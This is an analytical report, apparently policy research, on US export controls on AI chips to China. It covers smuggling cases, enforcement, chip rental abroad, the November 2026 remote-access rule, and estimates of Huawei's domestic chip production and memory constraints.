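- Supermicro: in March prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager and a contractor. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, and the manager remains at large, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) records. The company is not a defendant. An inquiry led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, according to Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.
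- Megaspeed: the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation and has announced no charges. Singapore has been investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025.
- Taiwan: on 24 August prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They describe a senior Nvidia manager as the central figure, in what China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over illegal exports.
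- California: around the start of October federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company, whom they accuse of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. He faces up to 20 years in prison if a court convicts him.

Sun's plea is strong evidence that the Supermicro scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. When Epoch compiled its database, it noted a plea deal for only one of its chip counts, the 1,776 H100s in the case of the company Hao Global, which make up about 1 per cent of the chips on its list. The five American prosecutions that EconoTimes reviewed have since produced several guilty pleas and judgments, and a ruling that excluded key evidence.

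The Taiwanese indictment is rare in showing how much of an alleged diversion reached its destination. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the 130 servers (57 per cent) entered China, which at eight chips per server is 592 of 1,040 chips. If a similar share went missing in other schemes, Epoch would be right to discount the Supermicro figure heavily.

Megaspeed is the second-largest case in Epoch's database, after Supermicro, and it has not reached a court. Without it, the raw total of alleged smuggling would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents. Press and official accounts of the investigation are hard to reconcile. On 9 November, Stanciuc (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report that the Commerce Department had halted its investigation after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in. Eight days later, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline that mentions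 no halt. According to the timeline, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, requested Nvidia's records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June, before the Justice Department took the lead.

Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025 and has found no proof that the company smuggled chips. Nvidia is not a neutral source, because Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 2025, and conceded that he did not report it to Nvidia's board. He denies giving her sensitive information.

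### The enforcers

BIS both writes and enforces the export rules. According to CNAS, its total budget in 2025 was $191 million, and its enforcement spending had fallen in real terms even as it took on the Russian sanctions and the chip rules. The White House requested $313 million for the following year. CNAS put the enforcement budget at about $55 million and the likely profits from just three smuggling cases reported in the press at about $140 million. It suggested paying whistleblowers a share of the fines, as American securities regulators do, to bring in information that BIS cannot afford to collect itself.

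Prosecutions have become more common since then. The Justice Department counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration. It also reports that penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but gives no sums. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so a literal eighteen-fold rise would mean more than $5 billion in penalties. The comparison probably uses a narrower count.

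Official inspections may overstate how many chips are on site. The Supermicro indictment alleges that a Commerce official conducting an inspection saw dummy servers in place of real ones that had already gone to China. BIS cannot tell remotely where a chip is, though location checks built into chips might one day make that possible.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had not acknowledged the smuggling before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never knowingly diverted anything, and blamed resales several steps down the supply chain. In November the board had created a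 committee of independent directors to oversee export controls, and Nvidia began looking for a chief compliance officer. The board had also opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang, whom it removed and then reinstated within the month. None of this changes Nvidia's commercial incentive, because it earns the same on a chip whether the final user is in Malaysia or Shanghai, and faces penalties only if someone catches the diversion.

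### What arrests do to the flow

Each arrest reveals past smuggling and adds to the allegations in Epoch's database. Prices are the best available evidence of whether arrests also reduce new smuggling. If enforcement makes smuggled chips scarcer, they should become more expensive in China than elsewhere.

Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported in *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* that a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 7 million by the end of April 2026. In the United States, the price rose only from about $500,000 to $550,000. The premium for buying in China therefore rose from about 17 per cent to about 86 per cent. Their four industry sources said the sharpest rise came after the Supermicro charges in March.

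In 2024 the *Financial Times* found that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests that smuggled supply was plentiful. Tom's Hardware reported that a later survey by the newspaper found Chinese rents now match or exceed American ones. By then Taiwan and Malaysia had opened their own smuggling investigations, closing routes that traders had used.

Prices could have risen without any fall in smuggling, because Chinese demand was also growing very fast. Three leading Chinese developers reported six- or sevenfold increases in the use of their models between December and the following February and March. Legal supply was also short, because no Nvidia H200s had arrived by April even though both governments had approved their sale. But in earlier years, more demand brought in more smuggled chips at little extra cost, while in 2026 it mostly raised prices.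 Smugglers could no longer expand easily. This is good evidence that enforcement limited smuggling in the first half of the year, but much weaker evidence that it cut smuggling below its 2025 level.

The effect may not last. A premium of nearly half a million dollars on each server gives others a reason to replace the people under arrest, so the risk of prosecution has to stay high to deter them. Smugglers can also change routes. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Ten days later Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported on a CBS News investigation into US-based companies with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies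 in South-East Asia. Those deals may have been lawful, but the headquarters exemption will need to account for US-based companies with Chinese owners.

Better enforcement can reduce only future shipments. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers moved about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. Halving that rate would deprive Chinese developers of about 240,000 a year, roughly an eighth of all the compute in China at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips already there will keep working for years, although Nvidia refuses to service them, so a forecast of how long chip limits will delay Chinese developers should count them in full even if smuggling stops.

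## Counting compute obtained legally

Two-thirds of China's AI compute came from Chinese factories or from foreign chips that Nvidia and others could lawfully sell at the time, and smugglers supplied the rest. Chinese companies rent additional chips abroad. Officials can close the legal routes only with new rules, not arrests, so how long each route lasts depends on how quickly they notice it and write a rule against it.

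### Chips designed to fit under the limit

The October 2022 rule applied to a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic speed, cut its links from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the result as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Buyers kept the full computing power and lost a tolerable amount of efficiency when they spread a model across many chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

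In October 2023 BIS replaced its test of link speed with one based on total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if it packs that performance densely enough onto the silicon, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The density test stops a designer from selling the same computing power as several smaller chips.

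Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of about 2,370, a seventh of the H100's, and a low density. But the new test did not cover memory, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can serve a finished model, so counting H20s in H100-equivalents understates their value to a company with many users. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory or link speed. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* (2023) noted press reports from October 2023 that predicted updates to the rules at least once a year, but the H20 remained free of a licence requirement for longer than that.

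### Sales under licence

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped shipments. In July, expecting licences, it ordered another 300,000 and warned customers that demand might exceed supply. Chinese officials then questioned Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent about why they wanted American processors, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, and raised doubts about the chips' security. Washington had allowed sales again, but Beijing blocked them, partly to keep customers for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 came to about $50 million, roughly 1 per cent of sales in the April quarter.

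In December 2025 President Trump approved sales to China of a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100 and better memory, so each one counts as one H100-equivalent. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, with a TPP of about 40,000, do not. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which excludes new chips designed for the Chinese market, as the A800, H800 and H20 were.

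The exporter must certify that total shipments of the chip to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received, and that they will not delay any American order. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan therefore pass through American customs on the way to China, which lets the US government collect its 25 per cent as an import duty, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

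CNAS estimated that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s. That is more than Epoch's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025, and would have raised the compute in China by nearly half. But Beijing told companies to buy the chips only when necessary, and none had arrived by April 2026. In November buyers were still stockpiling restricted chips through the grey market, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). A university with close ties to the Chinese military had bought H200s the month before, despite being on an American blacklist. Buyers would have less reason to take those risks if licensed chips were plentiful. A forecast for the end of 2026 should allow for anything from zero to 900,000 licensed H200s, with most of the probability near zero.

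The January rule also kept the presumption of refusal for sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China. In the spring of 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy an H200 for use in Shanghai, and could expect to be refused a licence to buy one for its own data centre in Malaysia. It could, however, rent a faster Blackwell chip in someone else's Malaysian data centre without a licence.

### Renting abroad

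That gap went back to a January 2009 legal opinion in which BIS concluded that the export rules did not cover selling computing capacity over a network. BIS confirmed the opinion in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Remote access, the use of chips in another country over a network, was therefore legal even for chips that no Chinese company could import.

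In one fairly small documented deal, *The Wall Street Journal* found, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, gained the use of 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Nvidia first sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server maker, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, and lawyers considered the arrangement entirely legal. At two and a half H100s per Blackwell, the chips equal about 5,800 H100s, nearly three times the computing power DeepSeek used for V3.

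Aivres also supplied much larger operators. *The New York Times* found that it exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. It also found that the servers ultimately served ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers, as Asia Times reported. At the late-2025 American price of about $500,000 for an eight-chip server, $3 billion buys around 48,000 Blackwells, or 120,000 H100-equivalents.

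Part of that equipment went to Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under criminal investigation over possible diversion. Nvidia counted about 86,000 of its chips at Megaspeed's sites. If their mix matches that of the 50,000 missing chips in Epoch's database, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. AsiaOne reported that, according to Singapore filings, an Alibaba subsidiary helped finance a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed, but this does not establish how much of the capacity Chinese customers used. The missing chips do not count as rented compute.

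The AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule gives a cross-check. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the chip-research firm of that name, puts it at $12.58 billion. If that figure is the value of rental contracts, and an H100 rents for about $2 an hour, it would pay for about 240,000 H100s for three years. The rental price is an assumption, and some of the business may have come from customers outside China. Still, the evidence suggests that rented compute amounts to at least the low hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. That would add about a tenth to the roughly 1.9 million in China, and more if operators that reporters have not examined also had large Chinese customers.

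### Chinese owners in California

Aivres is the American subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which the US added to the Entity List in March 2023. The subsidiary, until then also called Inspur, changed its name. The listing did not cover Aivres, which holds Nvidia's highest partner status, according to *CBS* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of an American investigation. Nvidia needed no licence to sell to Aivres, because a sale to a company in California is not an export. Before November, a shipment from California to a Malaysian data centre also needed no licence if the data centre's owner was not Chinese.

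*2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (CBS News, 2026) also identified RiCloud AI, a San Jose company that C4ADS traced to Yuxing InfoTech, a holding company in Shenzhen. RiCloud is an Nvidia preferred partner, so it can buy the most powerful chips. According to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026), it recently agreed to lease $120 million of Nvidia servers to a Taiwanese whisky company that made $609,000 in profit last year. The servers are worth about 200 times that profit, so an exporter ought to ask who will really use them. The mismatch proves nothing by itself, however, and American authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any offence.

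RiCloud's lease therefore matters more as an example of the gap in the rules than for the compute it involved. Its servers would equal perhaps 5,000 H100s if the $120 million is their purchase price. Aivres's exports are far larger, but the count of rented chips already includes them, because the data centres that bought the servers rented to Chinese customers. Adding purchases in California separately would count the same chips twice.

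### The rule of November 2026

BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), attaches a licence requirement to the chips rather than declaring renting to be an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre, in any country, that will provide a significant volume of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The requirement still applies after the sale, so an operator that later starts serving such customers needs a licence even if it had no part in the original purchase.

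BIS will decide applications case by case, a more lenient policy than the presumption of refusal it applies to most chip sales to the same companies. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

The same rule contains the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and lets the Commerce Secretary add countries. Stan (2026) writes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the exemption for buyers with an American headquarters also covers those with an American ultimate parent, and that it depends on monthly reports. Aivres and RiCloud could not safely rely on the exemption, because other parts of the export rules treat a company with a Chinese parent as Chinese. But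 the rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, so on a plain reading it does not cover chips that a Chinese-owned company buys and runs in California.

### What the threshold allows

A volume of compute becomes significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. At 16-bit precision, that is 750,000 trillion operations a second, the peak speed of about 760 H100s or 300 Blackwells. Running continuously at that speed for ninety days, a cluster would perform about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Large training runs usually achieve about a third of their chips' peak speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. At 35 per cent of peak, the cluster would perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days, or 8 × 10^24 in a year.

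This table sets that rate against known runs. Meta published the figure for Llama, and the other two are Epoch's estimates.

| Training run | Size in FLOP | Time on a cluster at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 3.4 × 10^24 | 5 months |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2½ years |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4½ years |
| A run at California's legal threshold | 10^26 | 12 years |

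DeepSeek's own records allow a check without any assumption about efficiency. The final training run of V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, and 760 chips provide 1.6 million chip-hours in ninety days. A tenant just under the limit could therefore reproduce V3 in about five months, but could not train a model the size of GPT-4 in any useful time. Developers also need several times the compute of the final run for experiments, and most would have to run those experiments elsewhere. However, all three runs are at least two years old, and better methods have since reduced the compute needed to match them.

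The limit applies to how much computing power a tenant has in use, not how long the tenant keeps it. Every deal described above far exceeds it. INF Tech's cluster was nearly eight times the limit, and Megaspeed's sites together hold about 250 times the limit.

An operator cannot escape the limit by dividing a large cluster between buildings that work as one, because BIS adds together linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites without such links count separately. Using separate sites helps little with training, as long as developers cannot train one model well over sites that exchange updates only occasionally. It helps more with inference, because each site can run its own copy of a finished model. The rule should therefore restrict training abroad much more than inference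 abroad. SemiAnalysis likewise expects Chinese developers to train at home and run inference overseas. They would then have to fit training onto the chips they have in China, where the controls on physical shipments apply.

### Objections to the rule

One weakness is the word "knowledge". A customer can rent a cluster and pass the capacity to someone else, so the operator has to find out who owns its customer, who uses the chips and whether that user has customers of its own. BIS requires these checks but can't do many itself with an enforcement budget of around $55 million. It learns what happens inside a data centre mainly from the operator. The recommender exemption is hard to police for the same reason. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models, and both can run on the same chips.

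Chips already in use are harder to control than new ones. A data centre that was already serving Chinese customers has ninety days from 19 November to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", but nobody will remove its servers. The rule will probably work best on growing companies, because the threat matters more to an operator that expects to buy Nvidia's next generation than to one that has all the chips it wants.

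The legal basis is also open to challenge. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to restricted technology. The Senate has not voted on it. BIS went ahead by regulating the chips, relying on a 2018 law that let it skip the usual notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about past data-centre deals "significant but contestable". BIS also said publicly that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen another BIS rule written outside BIS. The arrangement shows strong White House backing, but BIS must enforce a text that other officials drafted.

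Host countries bear much of the burden. A Thai industry source quoted in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) expects slower purchases, spending on customer checks, and partly empty data centres if they lose Chinese tenants. Amazon, Microsoft and Google qualify for the headquarters exemption, so customers who want to be sure of getting the latest chips may leave Thai operators for American ones. Chinese cloud companies in Thailand may switch to Chinese chips. Governments that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions and a lower status in the export rules. That risk gives them a reason to help enforce a rule they did not write, but it may also make them want suppliers that Washington does not control.

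In the first weeks, sellers went further than the rule requires. Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers to suspend server shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026). It is unclear how long the suspension will last. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some sellers refuse to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms, although the law allows such rentals below the threshold. Owners have put thousands of B300s up for sale, apparently because the data centres that were to use them had Chinese customers. The SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes investors pulling back from anything connected with China.

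This caution may restrict Chinese developers more than the rule itself, but it will probably fade as lawyers work out what is allowed and BIS grants or refuses the first licences. Beijing's response could also change it. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

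### How long each gap stayed open

Each period below starts in the month a control took effect. For the 2022 rule, the period runs from its announcement to the announcement of its successor.

| Control | Lawful response | Next control | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022: limit on speed combined with link speed | A800 and H800 | October 2023: limit on processing performance | 12 |
| November 2023: limit on processing performance | H20 | April 2025: licence for the H20 | 17 |
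| April 2025: licence for the H20 | Nvidia lobbied, and Washington approved sales again in August | Beijing discouraged purchases from the same summer | 4, to the reversal |
| November 2023: licences worldwide for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies | Renting from other companies' data centres | November 2026: licence for data centres that supply them | 36 |
| March 2023: Inspur on the Entity List | Its American subsidiary kept trading as Aivres | None by early December 2026 | 45 so far |

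Washington took twelve to seventeen months to restrict chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with its export rules. It took three years to act against renting, and it has not yet acted against Aivres. This is partly because officials can restrict a new chip by changing a number in the rules, whereas restricting rental meant narrowing a legal position from 2009 and burdening friendly governments and American companies. Lawful renters had no reason to hide, so the delay was due more to politics than to difficulty detecting them.

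On 12 November, four days before the rental rule was announced, Reuters reported that several Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they expected new curbs. The reservations will help them only if the operators keep serving them after 17 February 2027. By then, each operator above the threshold must get a licence, rent less to Chinese companies, or risk losing its supply of new American chips.

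## Estimating what a cut-off country can make for itself

A Chinese developer that can neither import chips nor rent them abroad has to use what Chinese factories produce. Huawei, the telecoms company that designs the Ascend series of AI chips, accounts for about 80 per cent of domestic AI compute production, so most estimates of Chinese output are in effect estimates of Ascend output. Huawei publishes specifications and release dates but not production totals, so analysts have to reconstruct them from the steps of manufacturing.

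A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit, called dies, on each wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. The yield is the share of dies that work. A packaging plant then joins one or two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, to a set of memory chips. To estimate how many finished chips the logic supply allows, analysts multiply the number of wafers started by the dies per wafer and the yield, then divide by the number of logic dies in each finished chip. They do a similar calculation for memory, and production cannot exceed the smaller of the two results. Multiplying that limit by each finished chip's performance relative to Nvidia's H100 gives the maximum output in H100-equivalents.

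*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises the most detailed attempt at such an estimate, a study that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The study's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the about 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will ship.

### Printing fine circuits with older machines

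The US and Dutch governments have kept extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China since 2019. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate that this was the clearest success of the controls. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses older deep ultraviolet machines instead. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, so SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes. Each extra pass takes machine time and can misalign a layer or introduce a defect.

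SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. A teardown of a Huawei phone processor made with N+3 found real progress in density but a large gap in efficiency (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

Larger dies have lower yields because each is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 per cent, which implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table uses that rate for two Ascend chips. For comparison, it uses a rate of 0.1, a common figure for a mature process, for Nvidia's H100.

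| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die (mm²) | 665 | 400 | 814 |
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 143 | 63 |
| Share without a defect | 18% | 35% | 44% |
| Logic dies in each chip | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chips per wafer | 7 | 25 | 28 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5 | 13 | 28 |

On these figures, it makes sense that Huawei shrank its dies between the 910C and the 950. It gave up a third of each chip's computing power and got more than twice as much from each wafer. The true counts are higher in all three columns, because designers switch off faulty parts of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that many variants of the Ascend 950 are in circulation because only a fraction of the logic dies and memory stacks meet the target specification. Estimates that assume every Ascend 950 runs at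 its advertised speed are therefore somewhat too high.

SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to go from starting a wafer to a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC. New production lines therefore add no chips for most of a year.

China is trying to build its own EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and that the government wanted chips from it by 2028. In September 2026 Epoch AI judged Chinese machines unlikely before 2030, which would hold SMIC to a process equivalent to 5 nanometres until then. ASML shipped its first research machines in 2006, and chipmakers did not use the technology for mass production until around 2019. Chinese engineers should need less time because they are copying a technology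 they know works, but a forecast to 2030 should still give Chinese EUV chips in volume only a small probability.

### Why memory sets the total

China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to mass-produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips need. Epoch estimates that Huawei has therefore used a different source of memory for each part of its 2026 output. The last column converts the number of chips to H100-equivalents, counting each Ascend 950 as 0.5 and each 910C as 0.76.

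| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory with lower bandwidth | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chinese-made HBM is enough for only one in six Ascend chips, but logic production would allow far more. At the yields above, SMIC would need about 100,000 wafers to make every die in the table, or fewer than 9,000 a month before packaging losses. In 2025 SemiAnalysis conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year and 60,000 in 2026. Even if the true yields were half as high, Huawei would need less than a third of the 2026 capacity.

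Some analysts disagree about which input is scarce. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that the lack of factory space is a more immediate problem than chip design. That may well be true for smaller designers, which have to queue behind Huawei. It could become true for Huawei too if it makes more chips like the 950PR, which avoid HBM and so use logic wafers faster.

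Huawei calls the memory in the 950PR HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the cheaper memory in phones, because it has half the bandwidth of the 910C's memory and a purported photograph shows it too far from the logic dies to be HBM. If Huawei's label is accurate, China can already make several times as much HBM as Epoch assumes, and the shortage will ease sooner.

CXMT's expansion matters more for later years. SemiAnalysis estimates that the company will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Finished chips come about five months after wafer starts, so most of this year's increase will appear in next year's Ascends. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output.

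In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200 times in total computing power. Epoch expects the memory advantage to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, for a gap of about 100 times. Memory controls account for most of the gap today, but on that forecast lithography controls will matter about as much by then.

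Epoch also modelled an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but several times all the AI compute in China today. The US would still lead, but China would no longer be short of compute for models of the size developers train now.

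Other estimates for 2026 are similar to Epoch's or lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted by Feith, put Huawei's output at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-class chips, or roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations made deliberately generous assumptions and got 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, close to Epoch's figure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is weaker confirmation of Epoch's estimate than it seems, because half of that estimate comes from a press report of Huawei's plans for the 950PR.

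### Stockpiles

According to the table above, more than a third of Huawei's 2026 compute relies on foreign memory that the company bought before the controls or obtained through smugglers. In the last months of 2024, before the United States restricted HBM, Chinese companies accumulated about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei's chips from late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, allowing for a fifth lost in packaging. The rest is enough for 280,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 430,000 with smuggled memory.

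Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. If so, the rule on HBM will have taken about two years to have its full effect on Huawei's production. Some of that delay was avoidable, since buyers expected the rule and had months to prepare for it.

The logic stockpile came from a failure of enforcement. TSMC made about 3 million Ascend dies for a Chinese customer acting for Huawei, which the US had barred from using TSMC's factories. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames TSMC for failing to check its customer and estimates that the dies are equivalent to about a million H100s. That is 1.5 times Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025. Epoch identifies the customer as Sophgo, a chip designer, and estimates that the wafers were worth about $500 million. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei. Epoch's estimate is consistent with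 3 million dies, since $500 million buys 50,000 wafers at around $10,000 each, and those hold about 4 million dies before defects.

Because of those TSMC dies, Huawei's earlier production figures are a poor guide to what China can make alone. The Decoder reports SemiAnalysis's estimates of 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, and says production in both years used TSMC dies. By Epoch's count, Huawei had sold about 600,000 of the single-die 910B and 907,000 of the two-die 910C by the end of March 2026. Those chips contain 2.4 million dies, and making them would have taken about 3 million after allowing for the same packaging losses. TSMC's dies could account for nearly every Ascend sold by then. SMIC certainly made the dies for some of them, but it is impossible to tell how many from the sales figures.

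In 2026, Huawei has had to rely mainly on SMIC for logic chips for the first time, and 2027 will be its first year without a large stockpile of foreign memory. A forecast that simply extends Huawei's growth since 2024 would count one-off supplies of logic chips and memory as lasting production capacity.

### Evidence from a data centre and a live service

Satellite pictures offer a partial check on these estimates. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye identified the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat they could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could draw. Plumes of vapour and blurred fan blades showed which buildings were running. These buildings can power about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to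 81,000 H100s, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 per cent of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The pictures are much better evidence of Horinger's power supply than of its chips. Cottier and Bye inferred the chip models from Epoch's own sales estimates, so Horinger cannot independently confirm those estimates. It does show how much electricity Huawei's weaker chips use. Its computers draw about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which would be enough for about 136,000 H100s.

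*Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) covers a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a site of that size using only Chinese chips and switched part of it on. At Horinger's number of chips per megawatt, a full gigawatt would hold about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's production for 2026. Z.ai could hardly have obtained that many. Epoch's search of China's main data-centre regions found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The building may well exist, but it is probably still mostly empty.

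Yet 7 per cent of the largest site's compute is still a lot. If Horinger's chips reached 35 per cent of their peak speed, as Nvidia chips typically do in large training runs, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. At half that efficiency, it would take about three months. Chinese developers are behind the frontier, but they can still reach the compute thresholds in American and European law.

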